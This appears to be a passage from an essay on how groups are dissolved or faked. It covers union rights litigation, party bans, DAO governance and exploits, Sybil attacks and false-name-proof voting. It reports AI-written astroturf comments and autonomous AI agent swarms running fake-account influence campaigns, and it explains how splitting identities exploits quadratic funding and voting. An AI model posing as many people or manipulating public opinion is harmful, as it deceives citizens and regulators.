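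It's also unclear who may hear the unions' complaints. The government argues that they must first go to the Federal Labor Relations Authority, which settles disputes between agencies and their employees. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because the order had removed these unions from the system that the Authority runs. But Bloomberg Government's *Trump Strips Federal Worker Union Rights as Legal Fights Drag On* reports that the D.C. Circuit seemed to side with the government at a hearing in December 2025. *FLRA ruling puts ball back in courts’ court on Trump’s union EOs* (Wagner, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Treasury employees' union argued that a recent decision by the Authority confirmed that the union could get no remedy there. If neither the courts nor the Authority would hear the case, nobody would check whether the president had used the power lawfully.

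Meanwhile, agencies have been ending their union contracts. In May 2025 the D.C. Circuit let the first order take effect, partly because the government had told agencies not to end contracts until the litigation was over. In February 2026 the government told them to go ahead, and the Internal Revenue Service ended its national agreement that month. In April, according to the unions' complaint in *American Federation of Government Employees Local 1410 v. Department of Defense* (2026), the defence secretary ordered the department to end almost all of its union contracts. Some of the workers covered by those contracts had had a union for more than 50 years.

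According to HCAMag's *Appeals court lets Trump strip collective bargaining from security agencies* (2026), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the terminations made harm to the unions more likely but thought a later win in court could largely repair it. That seems optimistic, because a court can restore a contract but can't easily bring back officials who have left or give a fair hearing to someone who lost their job two years earlier.

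A union that wins in court can still find the ruling hard to enforce, as the dispute at the Department of Veterans Affairs shows. In August 2026 a judge ordered the department to keep its AFGE contracts. An appeals panel then found that she had wrongly ruled on whether the department was complying with particular clauses (Wagner, 2026, *Appeals court seemingly OKs VA’s contested union contract expiration*). On November 20 the judge said that the department was "subverting" her order, but that she couldn't modify it while it was on hold and under appeal (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*).

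Congress could reverse the orders. In December 2025 twenty Republicans joined House Democrats to pass a bill restoring bargaining rights, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Union Ban Tests Presidential Power Before DC Circuit* reports that it still needed the Senate's approval and Trump's signature. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and unions have renewed their demands (Wagner 2026, *Post-midterms, federal unions push for pay raise, restoration of bargaining rights*). Overriding a veto would still take two-thirds of each chamber.

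### Breaking up monopolies

In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order to break up Standard Oil, which had dominated American oil refining, and it was split into 34 companies. The court was concerned about the harm Standard Oil did to competitors and customers. Shareholders received shares in each new company in proportion to their previous holdings, so they lost joint control of the industry but kept their property. Under allotment, members also received individual pieces of what the group had owned, but the government sold much of the rest to outsiders.

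Breaking up a company can destroy the savings that come from running it as one business, so courts now tend to ask whether a milder remedy would work. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split in two. An appeals court threw out the order the next year, partly because the judge had not held a hearing on the evidence about remedies. In September 2025 another judge found that the government had overreached by asking the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, because Google hadn't used Chrome to carry out its illegal conduct.

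Antitrust authorities also practise divide and rule. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised immunity to the first company that reports its price-fixing cartel before an investigation begins. Each member must then worry that another will confess first, and the cartel may collapse for the same reason that the bakers' lawsuit did. Posner and colleagues apply their theory to antitrust and accept that dividing a group can benefit society.

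Unions also raise a price, that of labour, by stopping their members from competing with one another. The usual defence is that one worker has little power against a large employer, so a union restores a balance, whereas a cartel of sellers takes advantage of customers who have no such organisation. This is persuasive for warehouse workers but less so for a profession that already controls who may enter it. The bakers' case also depends on what they do together. Suing the mill as a group only gets them what it owes them, but agreeing on a price with every other bakery in town would make their customers pay more.

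### Banning a political party

The European Court of Human Rights reviews party bans under the right to freedom of association. In June 1990 a group of Turkish politicians founded the United Communist Party of Turkey. Ten days later a prosecutor asked Turkey's Constitutional Court to dissolve the party, and in 1991 the court did. It objected to the word "communist" in the party's name and to the party's distinction between Turks and Kurds, which the judges thought endangered the country's unity. The party's property went to the state, and its leaders could not hold similar office in another party.

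In *United Communist Party of Turkey and Others v. Turkey* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Turkey had violated freedom of association by banning the party. The Court held that a party's name alone couldn't justify a ban, and found that this party had wanted to address the Kurdish question through democratic debate. Turkey had also banned the party before it had time to act, so there was no conduct to judge it by.

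Refah, or the Welfare Party, won the most seats in Turkey's 1995 election, and its leader, Necmettin Erbakan, became prime minister in 1996. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved the party in January 1998, and the European Court's Grand Chamber unanimously upheld the ban in *Refah Partisi and Others v. Turkey* (2003). The Grand Chamber asked whether there was plausible evidence of a sufficiently imminent threat to democracy, whether the leaders' acts and speeches could be attributed to the party, and whether, taken together, they clearly showed that the party wanted an undemocratic society. It found that Refah meant to introduce separate legal systems for different religions and to apply sharia to Muslims, and that some of its leaders had left open the use of force.

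Critics point out that Refah's programme contained none of this, that much of the evidence came from speeches made before it took office, and that its coalition government had not tried to introduce sharia. The court replied that a party may conceal its aims, and that a state need not wait until the party has the power to carry them out. The principle is sound, but it allows judges to ban a party for something it might never have done. The evidence was stronger in *Herri Batasuna and Batasuna v. Spain* (2009), where the court upheld a ban on Basque parties linked to ETA, an armed group that was still killing people.

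### Who gains, who decides and what members keep

Outsiders should be allowed to break up a group by force only if it harms others, and being a tough opponent isn't enough. A union costs an employer money, and a popular party takes seats from its rivals. If losses like these were enough, outsiders would be allowed to break up any group that served its members well.

People who would gain from breaking up a group should not decide whether to do it. Congress opened tribal land to settlers, who could vote for its members at a time when most Indians could not. The president who ended collective bargaining at federal agencies also runs the agencies that the unions bargain with, which is a reason for courts to look closely at his claims about national security. Governing parties have an interest in banning their competitors, so an independent court should decide on any ban, after hearing the party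 and considering milder measures, such as prosecuting individuals for what they did.

Members should also be able to form a new group that lacks whatever justified breaking up the old one. After Refah's dissolution, 152 of its members of parliament kept their seats, and many joined a successor, the Virtue Party. The Constitutional Court banned that party too in 2001. Some of its politicians then founded the Justice and Development Party, which presented itself as conservative rather than Islamist and won the 2002 election. Whether the ban achieved little or pushed the movement into accepting democratic rules, millions of voters still had someone to represent them.

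Permission to re-form means less if the group's property is gone. In 1934 Congress ended allotment and encouraged tribes to adopt constitutions and govern themselves again, but it did not give back the 90 million acres.

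## Can software turn its users into a group agent?

The groups described so far rely on people to count votes, keep accounts and carry out decisions. In a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, programs do much of this work. They hold the group's money on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep synchronized so that no single operator can rewrite it. Members may never meet, learn one another's names or sign anything.

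### From proposal to payment

Suppose 2,000 people set up a DAO to lend money to bakeries. Each sends some ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to a program and gets tokens in return. There are a million tokens, each with one vote.

A member who wants the DAO to lend the bakers' cooperative 50 ether usually raises the idea on a forum first. To call a binding vote, she may need to hold a minimum number of tokens or find a sponsor. Her formal proposal includes the instruction that will move the money. Holders then vote or delegate their votes to someone who follows the DAO closely. The program checks whether enough votes were cast (the quorum) and whether enough of them were in favour. In many DAOs a successful proposal then waits a few days so that people can inspect the instruction before the program carries it out.

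These rules resemble the internal decision structure in French's theory of corporations, and the program applies them more strictly than most companies would, because no treasurer can refuse to pay. But the program handles each proposal separately. If the members vote in January to keep 500 of their 1,000 ether in reserve and in June to lend out 600, it will make the loan unless someone has written the reserve into the code. Software can supply a voting procedure, but the group meets List and Pettit's standard for group agency only if its members, delegates or staff notice the contradiction and treat it as a mistake.

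### Who casts the votes?

*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) measured voting in 54 DAOs. In the median DAO, recent votes drew 4.3% of all tokens. At that rate, the bakery lenders would cast 43,000 of their million tokens, and just over 2% of the total could decide the result.

Delegation concentrates power further. The largest delegate held a median of 42% of delegated votes, and the ten largest together held 98%. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where the researchers could calculate it, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone. This doesn't prove control, because that delegate might still lose the vote. *Slaying the Dragon* reports a stricter measure from an analysis of 872 DAOs, in which project insiders had enough votes on average to steer decisions alone in 7.54% of cases.

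Some of this concentration comes from rules meant to help. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, 2026) traces it partly to delegation, staking (locking tokens up) and requirements that holders register tokens before voting. Holders who don't register leave more influence to those who do.

A DAO can also lose the ability to make decisions. In 11 of the 54 DAOs, the quorum was larger than the total number of delegated votes, so no proposal could pass unless more holders took part. Only 25 had finished a vote in the previous year. A dormant DAO's program may keep controlling its treasury long after the members have stopped forming joint judgments about how to spend it.

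The sample isn't typical of DAOs. Madhwal and colleagues started with 7,864 organisations on one voting platform and kept only those that met several conditions, including having a token they could match to market data. They also couldn't tell whether several delegates were the same person. Even so, the figures make it hard to infer that many people govern a DAO from the fact that many hold its tokens.

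Low turnout alone doesn't rule out group agency. Most shareholders don't run their companies either, and a few attentive delegates may keep a DAO's decisions consistent. But if one delegate makes all the decisions, the DAO is closer to the cooperative that a single baker has taken over from inside. The other holders can still withdraw their delegated votes, but this matters only if they are paying attention.

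### The DAO of 2016

The first famous DAO was called The DAO. In spring 2016 it raised about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million, to invest in projects its token holders would choose. A holder who disliked the majority's choices could split off and take a share of the money into a new "child" DAO.

On 17 June 2016 someone used this exit rule to drain about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. The program paid a departing member before it updated the record of what they were owed, so the attacker could collect the same share repeatedly. The rules kept the ether in a child DAO for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue about what to do.

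An anonymous letter in the attacker's name argued that the withdrawal was legitimate because the code allowed it, and The DAO's own terms gave the code priority over any description of it. But if a group consents to whatever its program permits, then The DAO consented to being robbed, which is a good reason not to treat code as the group's will. The token holders had adopted the program to carry out their decisions, and they never decided to give a stranger a third of the money.

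The token holders couldn't reverse the loss by voting in The DAO. Ethereum's developers instead wrote a new version of the blockchain's software that moved the money to a program from which holders could reclaim it. In an informal poll weighted by ether, 87% of the vote favoured the change, but the voters held only about 5% of all ether. On 20 July most of the miners, who ran the computers that added new entries to the ledger, switched to the new version. A minority kept the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the coins.

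The people who ran and used Ethereum therefore made the final decision, and many of them had never joined The DAO. The developers proposed the rescue but couldn't make everyone install the update, and the miners needed exchanges and users to accept the new chain as Ethereum. A DAO's votes are binding only as long as the people who maintain the blockchain it runs on accept them.

The split also left everyone who held ether with as many coins on each chain as they had before, so nobody had to divide assets the way a bakery splitting in two would have to divide its ovens. The value of each set of coins depended on how many people kept using that chain.

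### Control bought with borrowed votes

In April 2022 an attacker took over Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to stay worth a dollar. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for only seconds, used it to obtain more than two-thirds of the votes, and passed a proposal that handed over the project's funds. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept roughly $80 million of it after repaying the lenders.

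Token voting relies on the assumption that people with more money in a project have more reason to vote in its interest. Someone who borrows votes for a few seconds has no such reason. Even the bidder in a two-tier takeover owns the company afterwards and loses money if its value collapses.

The vote met Beanstalk's formal requirements, but it would be odd to conclude that its members had decided to give their money away. An outsider had used their procedure before they could respond, so they hadn't considered the proposal and chosen to act against their own interests. A valid vote count is therefore not enough to make a judgment the group's own.

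DAOs can make such attacks harder by counting only tokens that people held before voting opened, and by delaying the execution of approved proposals. A delay helps only if someone can cancel the proposal in time. Many DAOs therefore give a small committee the power to pause or cancel decisions, as Madhwal and colleagues describe. Members must then trust the committee not to block decisions merely because it dislikes them.

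### Leaving with a share of the treasury

Moloch DAO, which began funding work on Ethereum in 2019, lets members "ragequit" by giving up their shares in exchange for a proportional part of the treasury. Members who didn't vote yes on a proposal can leave during a waiting period after the vote, before the DAO spends the money. Those who voted yes have to wait until the program has carried out the proposal.

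Suppose a DAO has 1,000 ether and 100 shares. Holders of 60 shares vote to pay 500 ether to a firm they secretly own, which does nothing in return.

| | Held by the minority | Held by the majority and its firm |
|---|---|---|
| Before the vote | 400 | 600 |
| After the payment, if nobody can leave | 200 | 800 |
| After the payment, if the minority leaves first | 400 | 600 |

The majority gains 200 only if the minority can't leave. Appraisal rights protect dissenting shareholders in a similar way but require a court to value their shares. Moloch's rule only requires dividing the group's assets, which works for ether but wouldn't work for ovens. It also pays departing members nothing for the group's possible future earnings.

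Because of this protection, the DAO can't lock in its capital as a company can. To complete a ten-year project, it has to keep its members willing to stay throughout, or be able to finish with whatever capital remains after they leave.

Nouns DAO tested a related rule on a much larger treasury. From 2021 it auctioned one digital picture a day, called a Noun, and each Noun gave its holder one vote. The auction money went into the treasury, which paid for art, charity and publicity. By 2023 many holders thought the DAO was wasting the money, and Nouns were selling for less than their share of the treasury.

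Nouns' new rule allowed a fork if holders of at least 20% of the Nouns joined it. They would take their share of the treasury into a new DAO, and each could then withdraw individually. In September 2023, holders of 472 Nouns, more than half of those eligible, left with about 16,757 ether (35.5 per Noun), then worth some $27 million.

Critics said that many of those who left were traders who had bought Nouns only to cash them in. Anyone who paid 30 ether for a Noun could make 5.5 ether by leaving. The size of the exit is therefore a poor measure of how many members objected to the DAO's spending.

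In the traders' defence, their purchases gave unhappy holders a better price without the wait for the fork, much as appraisal funds do for small shareholders. The opportunity existed only because the market valued a Noun at less than its share of the DAO's money, presumably because buyers expected the DAO to spend that money badly. Those who stayed kept the same amount per Noun, but they lost more than half the budget for projects they had wanted to fund together.

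### When voters become partners

If several people run a business together without forming a company, the law may treat them as partners, each of whom can be liable for all the partnership's debts. California's definition covers people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership".

In 2021 the founders of bZx, a cryptocurrency trading platform, transferred control of the platform from their company to a DAO, hoping to put it beyond regulators' reach. Users who had lost money in a phishing attack sued. In March 2023 a California court ruled that, on the facts alleged, holders of the DAO's tokens could be partners and liable for negligence. The law firm Proskauer says the ruling appears to be the first to consider in substance what a DAO is under state law.

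Meanwhile, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, sued the same DAO under its new name, Ooki DAO, for running an unregistered trading business. It delivered the court papers through a chat box on the DAO's website and a post on its forum. Nobody appeared in the DAO's defence, and in June 2023 another California court ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. The judgment treats a DAO as an association that can be sued, but it is weak authority because nobody argued the other side. The court didn't order any individual voter to pay.

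The regulator counted token holders as members if they had voted. This is a poor way to assign blame, because it includes someone who voted against breaking the law and leaves out a large holder who never voted.

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* had defendants who contested the claims. Lido pools customers' ether, uses it to help run Ethereum, and keeps part of the reward. Andrew Samuels lost money on about 132 Lido tokens and sued, arguing that Lido should have registered them as securities. A company called Dolphin asked the court to dismiss the case against Lido, arguing that Lido was only software. Judge Chhabria refused in November 2024 because, according to the complaint, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people. Facts like these also support calling Lido a group agent.

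Four investment firms had also bought Lido tokens. Chhabria held that three of them, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, could plausibly be partners because they had taken part in governance or had the means and intention to do so. He dismissed the claim against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint alleged little more than a token purchase. The firms objected that partners normally have to agree before anyone new can join, whereas anybody can buy a token. Chhabria answered that Lido's founders could have agreed to waive that requirement when they designed Lido.

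This ruling leaves open whether the partners are only the founders, only large holders, or everyone who has voted or owns a token. Critics told DL News that even posting in a forum might now make someone liable, but the ruling doesn't go that far. It decided only that the case could proceed, and Samuels still had to prove the alleged facts. Eric Goldman, a law professor, points out that a later buyer who became a partner might take on liabilities from before the purchase. It is hard to see how a small holder could consent to that by clicking "buy", with no contract to read and no way of knowing who the other partners are.

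### Wyoming's nonprofit form

In 2021 Wyoming let DAOs register as limited liability companies, but few did. Fortune (2024) explains that such a company could be subject to securities law and, at the time, to federal rules on reporting its owners, which a DAO with thousands of anonymous members couldn't follow. In 2024 the state therefore created the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA, for DAOs with at least 100 members, so the nine bakers couldn't use it. A DUNA can own property, sign contracts and appear in court. It may earn revenue and pay members for their work, but it can't exist to make profits for them.

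Uniswap, a large cryptocurrency exchange that runs on software, has adopted the DUNA legal form. *Establish Uniswap Governance as "DUNI," a Wyoming DUNA* explains that anyone who holds Uniswap's token and votes, delegates or submits a proposal is a member, without having to give a name. Members aren't personally liable for the association's debts merely because they belong to it, though courts outside the United States may not recognise this protection.

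| | Ooki DAO, as the regulator defined it | Lido DAO, on Samuels's theory | Uniswap's DUNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small holder who votes | Member | Probably not a partner | Member, shielded from its debts |
| Large holder who never takes part | Not a member | Unclear | Not a member |
| Large holder active in governance | Member | Partner, liable for its debts | Member, shielded from its debts |

The new form also gives Uniswap's token holders authorised spokespeople of the kind Pettit describes. The Uniswap Foundation and a firm called Cowrie do things a program can't, such as file taxes and hire lawyers, with $16.5 million set aside for such costs. The members can vote to replace both organisations. Neither has a formal veto, but the Foundation says both would be very unlikely to carry out a clearly unlawful proposal, so people could still prevent a vote from taking effect.

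Adoption has been slow. Blockworks's *Did crypto just have its LLC moment?* reported in August 2025 that most DAOs still preferred a Cayman Islands or Swiss entity, or none at all. The large adopters include Uniswap, Nouns and Syndicate Network Collective, according to a16z crypto's *The missing legal layer for DAOs*. That firm is the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen Horowitz, one of the investors Samuels sued, so it has a stake in shielding token holders from liability. Alabama and West Virginia passed similar laws in 2026, according to the newsletter Wyde.

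On 2 November 2026 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission said that, under federal securities law, people who take part in broad-based token voting generally aren't a "central party" in control of a network. *SEC Staff Says Token Holders Who Vote Don't Automatically Control a Network* (Daodu, 2026) explains that this makes their tokens less likely to count as securities. Voters generally don't count as a group for this purpose unless they are affiliated or have agreed outside the voting system to act together. So token holders can be members of one association in Wyoming while federal officials treat them as separate people. These positions are compatible because people can belong to an organisation without jointly controlling the network it helps to govern.

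The nonprofit form fits less easily with letting members exit by code. If a DUNA can't exist to make profits for its members, a rule that lets them buy in cheaply and leave with a larger share of the treasury needs some other justification. Since July 2026, Wyoming has also required a DUNA that closes down to distribute its assets according to federal law, even if its program would have paid them out differently.

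## How can a real group be told from a manufactured one?

Anyone can vote in Uniswap's association without giving a name, so a thousand of its voters could be one person with a thousand accounts. Token voting limits the damage, because splitting a million tokens among a thousand accounts creates no extra votes. Elections, petitions and public consultations count people instead, so someone can gain influence by inventing people. A group of real people can also be fake if someone else supplies their opinions or controls the organisation that speaks for them.

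### Members who don't exist

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million. In 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that about 18 million of them were fake. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that 7.7 million of them apparently came from one college student in California, who wanted to keep the rules.

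On the other side, the largest broadband companies secretly funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million comments for repealing net neutrality. They paid more than $4 million to lead generators, firms that collect people's details for marketing, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). Many of the comments used the names of real people who had not commented. One was Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years earlier (report excerpt reprinted in beSpacific's *Fake Comments*, 2021). Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, but New York Attorney General Letitia James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

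The comment totals were useless as evidence of what the public wanted. The FCC was supposed to weigh arguments rather than count signatures, so the fake comments may not have changed its decision. But the industry presumably paid millions for comments because it thought the number would matter.

### Real people, someone else's opinion

In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the plan. They came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for "grassroots" advocacy, and a public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that Government Technology republished.

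Staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. At least three said they hadn't written the message or didn't know about it, according to campaigners quoted in CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). Their replies show that some comments were false, but not how many. It's also unclear how much of the text AI wrote. Planning Magazine says only that an AI platform "may have helped" generate the emails.

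If the other senders did agree to take part, it's harder to say what was wrong. Unions and churches have long given supporters a letter to sign, and people who sign someone else's words may mean them. The campaign becomes astroturfing, or fake grassroots support, when a sponsor hides its role and passes its own opinion off as the signers'. AI makes this easier because it can word every letter differently, so one consultant's argument looks like the work of 20,000 people.

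A regulator could ask a random sample of senders whether they knew what went out in their name and agreed with it. If staff reached 200 of them and 120 said no, 60% of the comments would be suspect, give or take seven percentage points. People who don't answer would make the estimate less certain, but sampling takes far less work than checking everyone.

### A union that the employer controls

A headcount or a survey would not expose a company union, because its members exist and may sincerely like it. Many American employers set up these unions in the early twentieth century, often to keep independent unions out. The National Labor Relations Act bans employer-run unions and also forbids employers to interfere with how a labour organisation is formed or run, or to support it financially.

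In 1939 the Supreme Court applied this ban to an employees' committee at the Newport News shipyard. The company could block any change to the committee's rules, which the Court said deprived workers of the freedom the Act guaranteed them. It didn't matter that the committee might have prevented disputes or that the company meant well. The workers could form their own judgments, but the company had a veto over how those judgments became the group's.

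The ban can also prohibit useful committees. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board applied it to Electromation, an Indiana manufacturer that had set up committees of workers and managers to discuss matters such as pay and absences. Critics argued that the ruling left non-union workers with fewer ways to be heard. Congress passed a bill to relax the ban, but President Clinton vetoed it in 1996. The critics have a point, since a committee that managers convene can still fix real problems. The danger is that the employer will treat the committee's agreement as the workers' consent.

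Spotting this kind of fake requires finding out who funds the organisation, who can change its rules and who can remove its officers. Those facts are often easier to check than whether 20,000 emails came from 20,000 people.

### Why strangers can't prove that they are different people

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many to gain the weight of many. The computer scientist John Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), studied computers that know one another only through the messages they exchange. Without a trusted authority, they can admit a newcomer only after testing it themselves or because others vouch for it. Suppose an online forum admits any account that solves a puzzle, which takes an ordinary laptop one minute. Douceur's four results then work out as follows:

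- Someone with 500 times a laptop's computing power can open 500 accounts in that minute.
- If accounts can take the test at different times, even an ordinary laptop can open 1,440 a day, one after another.
- If three members' word is enough to admit a newcomer, one person with three accounts can admit as many more as they like.
- If 3,000 honest members each run the test at a time of their own choosing, a single laptop can present a different name to each set of three. Each set vouches for the name it tested, which makes 1,000 accounts.

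To prevent all this, everyone would need nearly equal resources, all the members would have to test all the newcomers at the same moment, and more members would have to vouch for each newcomer than there are attackers. Douceur concludes that large networks cannot meet these conditions, so they need an authority that certifies who is who. That authority may be easy to overlook, as when a system allows one account per internet address and so relies on whoever hands out the addresses.

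The result depends on the members being strangers who never meet. The nine bakers can see that there are nine of them.

### What a false name can earn

Quadratic funding shows how much can depend on the headcount. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed it as a remedy for free riding, the problem that also leaves unions short of dues. Donors give to projects they value, and a sponsor tops up the gifts so that each project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of the gifts:

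*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

A project with many small donors therefore gets a much larger subsidy than one with a single rich donor, on the theory that it benefits more people. But the formula rewards anyone who can split a gift among false names:

| Donors | Gift from each | Total given | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 400 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 2,500 |
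| 100 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

If the 100 donors are one person and the project is that person's bank account, the sponsor has just given them 9,900.

A sponsor with a limited budget can pay a fraction α of the quadratic amount, plus a fraction 1 − α of the sum of the gifts. Buterin and colleagues consider α = 0.1 and a fraudster who gives $1 under each of 20 names. They calculate that the project gets $40, twice what the fraudster gave, and that the fraud needs more than ten names to make a profit. But they leave out the second part of the formula, which adds $18. The fraudster actually turns $20 into $58, and even two names make a small profit.

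Real people can collude too, but less reliably than one person's false names, because only real people can cheat each other. Suppose 100 people give $1,000 each at α = 0.1 and share the resulting $1.09 million equally. Anyone who secretly keeps their $1,000 and still takes a share ends up $792 better off, so the scheme may fail.

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has used quadratic funding since 2018 to divide fixed pools, usually of $50,000 to $200,000, so extra money for one project comes out of the others' share. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, found that the formula could go wrong even when every donor was real. The formula assumes that people give only because they themselves benefit. A project that benefits one person with many loyal friends can therefore take money from a project that benefits two people with none. Six of the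 eight funding organisers interviewed for the paper complained that the system favoured popular projects.

Gitcoin mostly switched to a formula designed by Miller and colleagues, which gives less weight to donors who are connected with one another. This reduces what a ring of fake accounts can gain, but it may also penalise a real community for being close-knit.

### What identity checks and credentials cost

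An authority that certifies each person once would stop Sybil attacks, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for doing this. In practice, someone has to check people by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive. A passport check also reveals who a member is, when the group may only need to know that they are a real person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) adds that around 850 million people have no official identity document and that AI can fake a selfie of someone holding a driving licence. Phone numbers and email addresses are cheaper to check, but one person can get many of them.

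Adler and colleagues propose a credential that proves only that its holder is a person. An issuer, such as a tax office, checks each applicant and gives them at most one. When the holder joins a forum, their phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The forum receives a pseudonym that works only there, so it can refuse a second account, but neither the forum nor the issuer can connect the pseudonym to the person or to what they do elsewhere. Adler and colleagues thought AI could neither pass as a person offline nor break modern cryptography, and the design relies on both limits.

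This seems the best of the identity-based defences, though it has drawbacks. An issuer could secretly create extra credentials, and a hostile government could deny them to dissidents. People may sell or lose theirs, and nobody may believe those who don't have one. The limit also applies to each issuer separately, so a forum that accepts credentials from five issuers may let one person open five accounts.

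Even a perfect credential couldn't expose a company union or show that a letter expresses its sender's view. It would have stopped the student's 7.7 million comments, but it would not have stopped a consultant who persuaded 20,000 credential holders to let AI write in their names.

### Why fees don't solve the problem

Another defence is to charge for each account. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, studied what this does in DAOs that use quadratic voting, where an account with *w* tokens gets √*w* votes. The idea is to stop rich holders from dominating, but they can get round it by splitting their tokens. If each account costs *c* tokens in fees, an attacker with *a* tokens does best to put *c* tokens in each account, which gives about:

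*a*/(2√*c*) votes

Someone with 10,000 tokens in one account gets 100 votes. If opening an account costs 1 token, they can open 5,000 accounts holding 1 token each and get 5,000 votes. A fee of 25 tokens reduces this to 200 accounts and 1,000 votes, but an attacker with twice the money still gets twice the votes, and an honest member with 20 tokens can't afford to vote. A refundable deposit is easier on honest members, but attackers also get their deposits back.

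Bennett and colleagues replayed past decisions of five large DAOs under quadratic voting. They estimate that an attacker could have captured a $300 million vote at Uniswap for about $75,000. Fees that rose steeply with each extra account would work better, but the DAO could charge them only if it knew which accounts belonged to the same person.

### Voting rules that false names can't exploit

A group that can't identify its members could choose a voting rule under which extra votes are useless. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) proves how much a group must give up to do this. It considers rules under which nobody gains by casting the same vote again and nobody loses by voting. Suppose Ana's vote is followed by an identical one. The first condition means the copy can't improve the result for people with her preferences, and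 the second means it can't make the result worse for them, so the result must stay the same.

Such a rule can depend on which opinions people hold, but not on how many people hold each one. It therefore treats a vote of 100 to 1 the same as a vote of 1 to 1, and if it also treats the two options alike and doesn't use chance, it can't choose between them. The group could keep the status quo unless everyone agrees to change it, but then a single voter can block any change.

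Tossing a coin whenever voters disagree would treat both options fairly, but it ignores nearly everything they say. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, show that a small cost for each extra vote helps a great deal. If winning is worth 1 to a voter and an extra vote costs *c*, the rule can let each vote of the margin raise the leading option's chance of winning by *c*. An extra vote then gains at most what it costs. With *c* = 0.15, the larger side's chances are:

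| Votes | If extra votes are free | If each costs 0.15 | If voters can also share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 50% | 65% | 54% |
| 7 to 2 | 50% | 100% | 72% |
| 100 to 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

In large elections that aren't nearly tied, the rule in the third column almost always picks the majority's choice. But it doesn't stop allies from splitting the cost of a false vote that helps them all, and a rule that does is much less responsive to votes. Wagman and Conitzer show that if an extra vote costs 0.1 and each option has between a third and two thirds of the support, such a rule would pick the minority's choice at least 40% of the time in a very large electorate. The bakers would do better if they knew which voters were real.

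### Coordinated AI personas

Older fake accounts were often recognizable because they posted the same text at the same time. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that AI agents can keep up separate identities for months, vary what they write and adjust to people's replies while pursuing one goal. This could make one opinion look like a conclusion that many people reached independently, and a crowd's judgment is good evidence only if its members judge independently.

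Such a swarm deceives by claiming to be many people, and a causal test of group agency wouldn't expose that. The swarm might well count as one agent by Jørgensen and colleagues' standard, so a rule that protected every group agent's boundary would seem to cover it.

The New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported that by September 2026, Iran, China and groups in Israel had released hundreds of AI agents. The agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. According to US officials, the agents handled every stage, though the campaigns were crude.

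Other operations have invented organisations as well as people. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a fake research institute that a Russia-linked operation built with ChatGPT. The institute listed real experts, including some of the Council's own, who had never agreed to take part. Its posts reached few people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that used a fake think tank, invented journalists and mass commenting.

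The evidence that these campaigns exist is much stronger than the evidence that they change minds. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can make influence campaigns larger and better but considers their effect on public opinion an open question. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's human-run 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI agents could reach more people at less cost, so their effects may be larger. But *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) cautions that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous, self-reinforcing swarms are in wide use. People still direct many coordinated personas.

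### Real groups mistaken for fakes

As fakes improve, it becomes easier to dismiss real opponents as bots. After strikes on data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex, viral posts claimed that the bots behind three right-wing movements, Germany's AfD, America's MAGA and Britain's Reform UK, had stopped posting. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity. This removes the evidence for the claim, though it doesn't prove that every account was genuine, since bots could have been running elsewhere.

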